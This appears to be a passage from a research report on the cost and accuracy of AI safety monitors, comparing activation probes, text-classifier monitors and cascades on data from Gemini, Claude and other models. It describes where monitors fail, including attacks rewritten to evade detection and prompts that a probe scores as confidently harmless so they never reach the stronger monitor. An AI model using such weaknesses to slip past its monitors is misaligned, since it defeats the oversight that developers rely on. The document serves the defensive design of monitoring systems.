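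| Running the text monitor (r_text) | $0.10 per transcript |
| Running a probe (r_probe) | $0.00001 per transcript |

The probes then become cheaper after ($6,000 − $1,000) / $0.09999, or about 50,000 transcripts per model. A popular coding agent would pass that quickly, while a model used by one small team might never reach it.

The validation cost V doesn't appear in the break-even point N* because the example assumes both monitors need the same testing. A text monitor may need less testing, because model updates affect it less directly. If validating the text monitor cost $5,000 less per model, the break-even point would double to 100,000.

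The price of the text monitor matters far more. The break-even point rises to about 13 million transcripts per model if the monitor costs $0.0004 per transcript instead of $0.10. Both prices are realistic. Ferrao and Kumar's results imply a cost of about $0.095 per transcript for Claude Opus 4.6, which reasons before it answers, and about $0.00041 for their own monitor, Gleipnir 27B, which was about as accurate on the same benchmarks.

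### False alarms

Nearly all transcripts are harmless, so reviewing adds roughly

review cost per transcript = false-positive rate × cost of one review

A five-minute review at $60 an hour costs $5, so a false-positive rate of 1% adds $0.05 per transcript. Suppose the probe flags 2% of harmless transcripts, while a text monitor that costs $0.10 per transcript flags 1% and has the same recall. The extra reviews use up half of the probe's savings and double the break-even point. If the probe flags 3%, it never becomes cheaper.

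A probe loses its entire cost advantage over the $0.0004 text monitor if it raises one more false alarm per 10,000 transcripts. Once text monitors are this cheap, a developer who pays people to review alarms should choose the more accurate monitor and mostly ignore the running cost.

In a system like Claude Code's auto mode, a false alarm blocks a harmless action without going to a reviewer, and the agent has to find another way. After repeated blocks, the agent stops and waits for the user. A monitor that checks actions before they run also delays every action, even when it raises no alarm.

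### Running a text monitor

Pramod and colleagues give a formula for the cost of a language-model monitor, which in simplified form is

cost = input price × tokens read + output price × tokens written

The number of tokens a monitor reads depends on how often it checks. For a transcript with 50 messages of 250 tokens each, one check at the end reads 12,500 tokens. A monitor that rereads the transcript so far after each message reads 250 × (1 + 2 + … + 50) = 318,750 tokens, about 25 times as many.

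Prefix caching avoids most of this repeated computation by storing the results for the part of the transcript the monitor has already read. On 96 agent transcripts, it made checking every action 3.7 times faster for Gleipnir 27B. With caching, checking every action cost $1.79 per 1,000 transcripts on a GPU rented by the hour. At the same price per token, a single check at the end would cost about $0.54.

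A monitor writes more tokens if it reasons before it answers. Ferrao and Kumar's base models took about ten times as long when they wrote an explanation first. Gleipnir writes no tokens, which accounts for much of its 229-fold price advantage over Claude Opus 4.6. Any model of the same size would be as cheap if used in the same way, even without Gleipnir's training. The comparison also uses Anthropic's retail price for Claude but only the cost of renting a GPU in constant use for Gleipnir.

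Training Gleipnir 27B took about 4.5 hours on one GPU, or about $36 at the hourly rate, not counting the teacher model's labels or earlier experiments. Most of G is therefore likely to be people's time. Running costs can still be large for a whole company. Ferrao and Kumar cite an August 2026 estimate by OpenAI that its monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it monitors.

### Running a probe

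A probe needs very little arithmetic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a probe that uses 4,096 activations from each of 46 layers needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, or 21,000 times as many.

Besides doing the probe's arithmetic, software has to collect the activations and move them to wherever the probe runs. *MCAIR* (2026) reports that its probes took less than 0.2 milliseconds per call, but this timing excludes moving the activations off the GPU. Published figures may therefore somewhat understate the resources probes use in a working system.

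Probes also need little extra compute only when whoever uses them already runs the monitored model. Anyone else can feed that model's text into their own model and probe that instead. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) tests this by replaying smaller models' text through Qwen2.5-32B. This takes a full pass through a 32-billion-parameter model, so the probe no longer needs less compute than text monitors.

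### Google's probes for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash with language models prompted to do the same job. The probe they selected cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as the language models and performed nearly as well overall. The table compares this probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash as a text monitor.

| Measure | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
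|---|---|---|
| False alarms on ordinary short prompts | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| False alarms on harmless security questions | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Missed attacks in short prompts | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Missed attacks spread over several turns | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Missed attacks rewritten to avoid detection | 42.5% | 20.7% |
| Weighted error over all tests | 2.6% | 2.0% |

Although the overall errors were similar, the probe missed about twice as many of the harder attacks and raised about twice as many false alarms on ordinary prompts. At the assumed $5 per review, the extra 0.4 percentage points of false alarms would cost 2 cents per prompt. The probe is therefore most useful if people don't review its alarms, or if a better monitor checks them first.

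These probes screen users' requests, so the results don't measure how well a probe would detect misbehaviour by Gemini itself. A probe for that could be about as cheap to run, but its accuracy might be very different.

### Cascades

A cascade runs a cheap monitor on everything and an expensive one only on some cases. Kramár and colleagues used two thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂:

- if the probe's score is at or below τ₁, treat the prompt as harmless
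- if the score is at or above τ₂, treat it as an attack
- if the score is in between, let the language model decide

The running cost is

r_probe + share sent on × r_text

The researchers chose the thresholds by first sending every validation prompt to the language model. They then let the probe decide more and more of the lowest- and highest-scoring prompts, starting with those where replacing the language model added the least error per call avoided.

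The best cascade sent about 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash and had a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone. This is possible because the probe was more reliable at extreme scores and the two monitors made partly different mistakes. But the confidence intervals overlap, so the improvement over Flash is uncertain.

The paper puts the cascade's cost at about one fiftieth of Flash's. If all prompts were equally long, sending 8% of them on to Flash would cost about one twelfth as much as sending them all. An appendix gives the share as about 3%, which fits the reported cost better, but the prompts sent on may also have been shorter than average. The saving is large even at 8%, which would reduce the cost in the assumed example from $0.10 to about $0.008 per transcript.

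A cascade still depends on the model that the probe was built for. If an update to that model raises the share of uncertain scores from 8% to 24%, the running cost triples. If the update pushes the scores of real attacks below τ₁, the language model never receives them. An attacker can exploit the same weakness by finding prompts that the probe confidently scores as harmless.

### Why long inputs make training expensive

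Google's probes use the activations of every token in a prompt. If one layer of a model has 4,096 activations per token, each stored in 2 bytes, a million-token prompt produces 8.2 gigabytes of activations from that layer alone. A training set of such prompts doesn't fit in the memory of the chips used for training, so the software has to keep loading it in small pieces. In Kramár and colleagues' tests, this made training 22 times as expensive.

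Training a probe only on short prompts avoids the expense of training on long ones, but the probe may then fail on long prompts. A linear probe that averaged its scores over the whole prompt missed 99% of the attacks in long prompts. Suppose a 100-token attack scores 5 per token and the remaining 999,900 tokens score −1. The average is −0.9994, almost the same as the −1 for a harmless prompt.

The selected probe instead takes a weighted average over each run of ten tokens and uses the highest result, which in this example is 5. It missed 3% of the long attacks, although the researchers had trained it only on short prompts. But a longer prompt gives it more chances to raise a false alarm, and it wrongly flagged 1.2% of long ordinary prompts.

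### Anthropic's cheap monitors

In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), Cunningham, Peng and colleagues studied other ways to reuse the main model's computations. They trained monitors on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of which asked for information about biological weapons, and compared these monitors with separate classifiers of several sizes.

A linear probe that scored every token did about as well as a separate classifier that costs 2% as much to run as the main model. Retraining only the last layer of a copy of the main model worked better. This monitor slightly beat a separate classifier that costs 25% as much as the main model, because it shares all the earlier layers with the model that is already running. Anthropic keeps its models' architecture confidential, so the paper's cost figures for the new monitors (0.1% for the probe and 4.25%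 for the retrained layer) are only illustrative.

Using either monitor as the first stage and the largest classifier as the second cut the cost more than tenfold with little loss of accuracy. The study covered only prompts, and nobody tried to attack these monitors.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues then built a production system that also checks Claude's replies. It looks for users trying to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, so it too targets misuse by people. The table shows how its cost fell.

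| Design | Computing cost (first design = 100) | Serious jailbreaks found per million attempts | Share of traffic flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and replies | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The small classifier cost about a third as much as the larger one and passed about 10% of traffic on to it, so the total was 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of the cost of running the larger classifier on everything. The probe cost almost nothing and passed on 5.5% of traffic, for a total of 0.055, about an eighth of the total with the small classifier.

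The lower jailbreak rate in the last row is weak evidence that the probe made the system safer, because it comes from a single successful attack in about 198,000 attempts. But nothing in the results suggests that using less computation made the system less safe. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the extra computation at roughly 1% on Claude Opus 4.0 traffic, compared with 23.7% for the original system.

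### Retraining or moving a probe

Rotating an old probe into a new model's coordinates could reduce B because it needs no new labels. Alpman and Altun measured the saving by counting how many labelled examples from the new model it took to train a probe that matched the rotated one. It took at most 4 examples for unsafe requests in XSTest, about 19 for harmful requests in general, 21 for true statements and 57 for hard maths problems. These numbers are rough, since another run gave 6, 28, 13 and 53. Matching the rotated probe took more examples when it was averaged from probes for several model families, with over 64 needed on two of the tasks.

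Labelling 4 to 57 examples costs $20 to $285, assuming $5 per label. A developer who still has the original labelled texts avoids this cost and only needs to run them through the new model once and briefly refit the monitor.

A moved probe takes the same compute to run as a newly trained one, because the developer can do the rotation in advance and store the resulting weights. In Alpman and Altun's tests, each probe took up 16 kilobytes and ran in 0.0037 milliseconds per prompt on an ordinary processor. Bakker and Louizos's angle method needed 148 megabytes of stored anchor activations and ran in about 7 milliseconds. Two small language models used as text classifiers ran in 42 and 158 milliseconds and used 224 to 352 megabytes of GPU memory.

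Text classifiers can also need very little compute. One that scores a prompt only by the words it contains took less than half a millisecond and caught 92% of prompt injections at a 1% false-positive rate, compared with 85% for the moved probe. But it flagged 22% of harmless prompts that contained suspicious words, while the probe flagged none.

False alarms can cost more than everything else. Alpman and Altun set thresholds to flag 5% of harmless prompts from a different dataset, but the moved probes flagged 31% of safe XSTest prompts and newly trained probes flagged 27%. Even with a threshold that correctly holds the false-positive rate to 1%, only 7.9% of the moved probe's alarms would be real if one prompt in 1,000 is an injection. At $5 per review, the developer would spend nearly $60 reviewing harmless prompts for every injection found.

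### Training and testing with few bad examples

Building a probe costs more if its labels depend on what the new model does, because the developer needs fresh output from that model. In Bakker and Louizos's experiments, generating replies used more computing than any other step, and fitting the probes used little. *Doomed from the Start* (2026), which uses probes to stop agent runs that are likely to fail, reports that collecting complete runs can be expensive even though training the probes is cheap.

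For misbehaviour, the harder problem is finding enough bad examples. Tyagi and Heimersheim trained probes to detect spam and dishonesty using only 1 to 10 bad examples. On average, adding many harmless examples worked better than using equal numbers of harmless and bad ones. Adding bad examples written by a language model helped about as much as doubling the number of real ones, though too many generated examples made the probes worse. Probes on larger models needed fewer bad examples. Spam is much easier to recognise than sabotage, so these results may not carry over to the cases that matter most.

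A developer may therefore be able to train a probe on a handful of bad examples, but validating it takes many more. If a probe catches 9 of 10 bad cases, its true recall could be from about 55% to nearly 100%. Measuring a recall of 80% to within 5 percentage points takes about 250 bad cases, several times the number of labels saved by moving a probe to a new model. Measuring a 1% false-positive rate to within 0.2 points takes about 9,500 harmless transcripts, which are much easier to get. The developer can reuse the same test texts with every new model if the monitor checks users' requests, but someone has to collect or provoke new cases for each model if it checks for misbehaviour by the model itself. Text monitors need these new cases as much as probes do.
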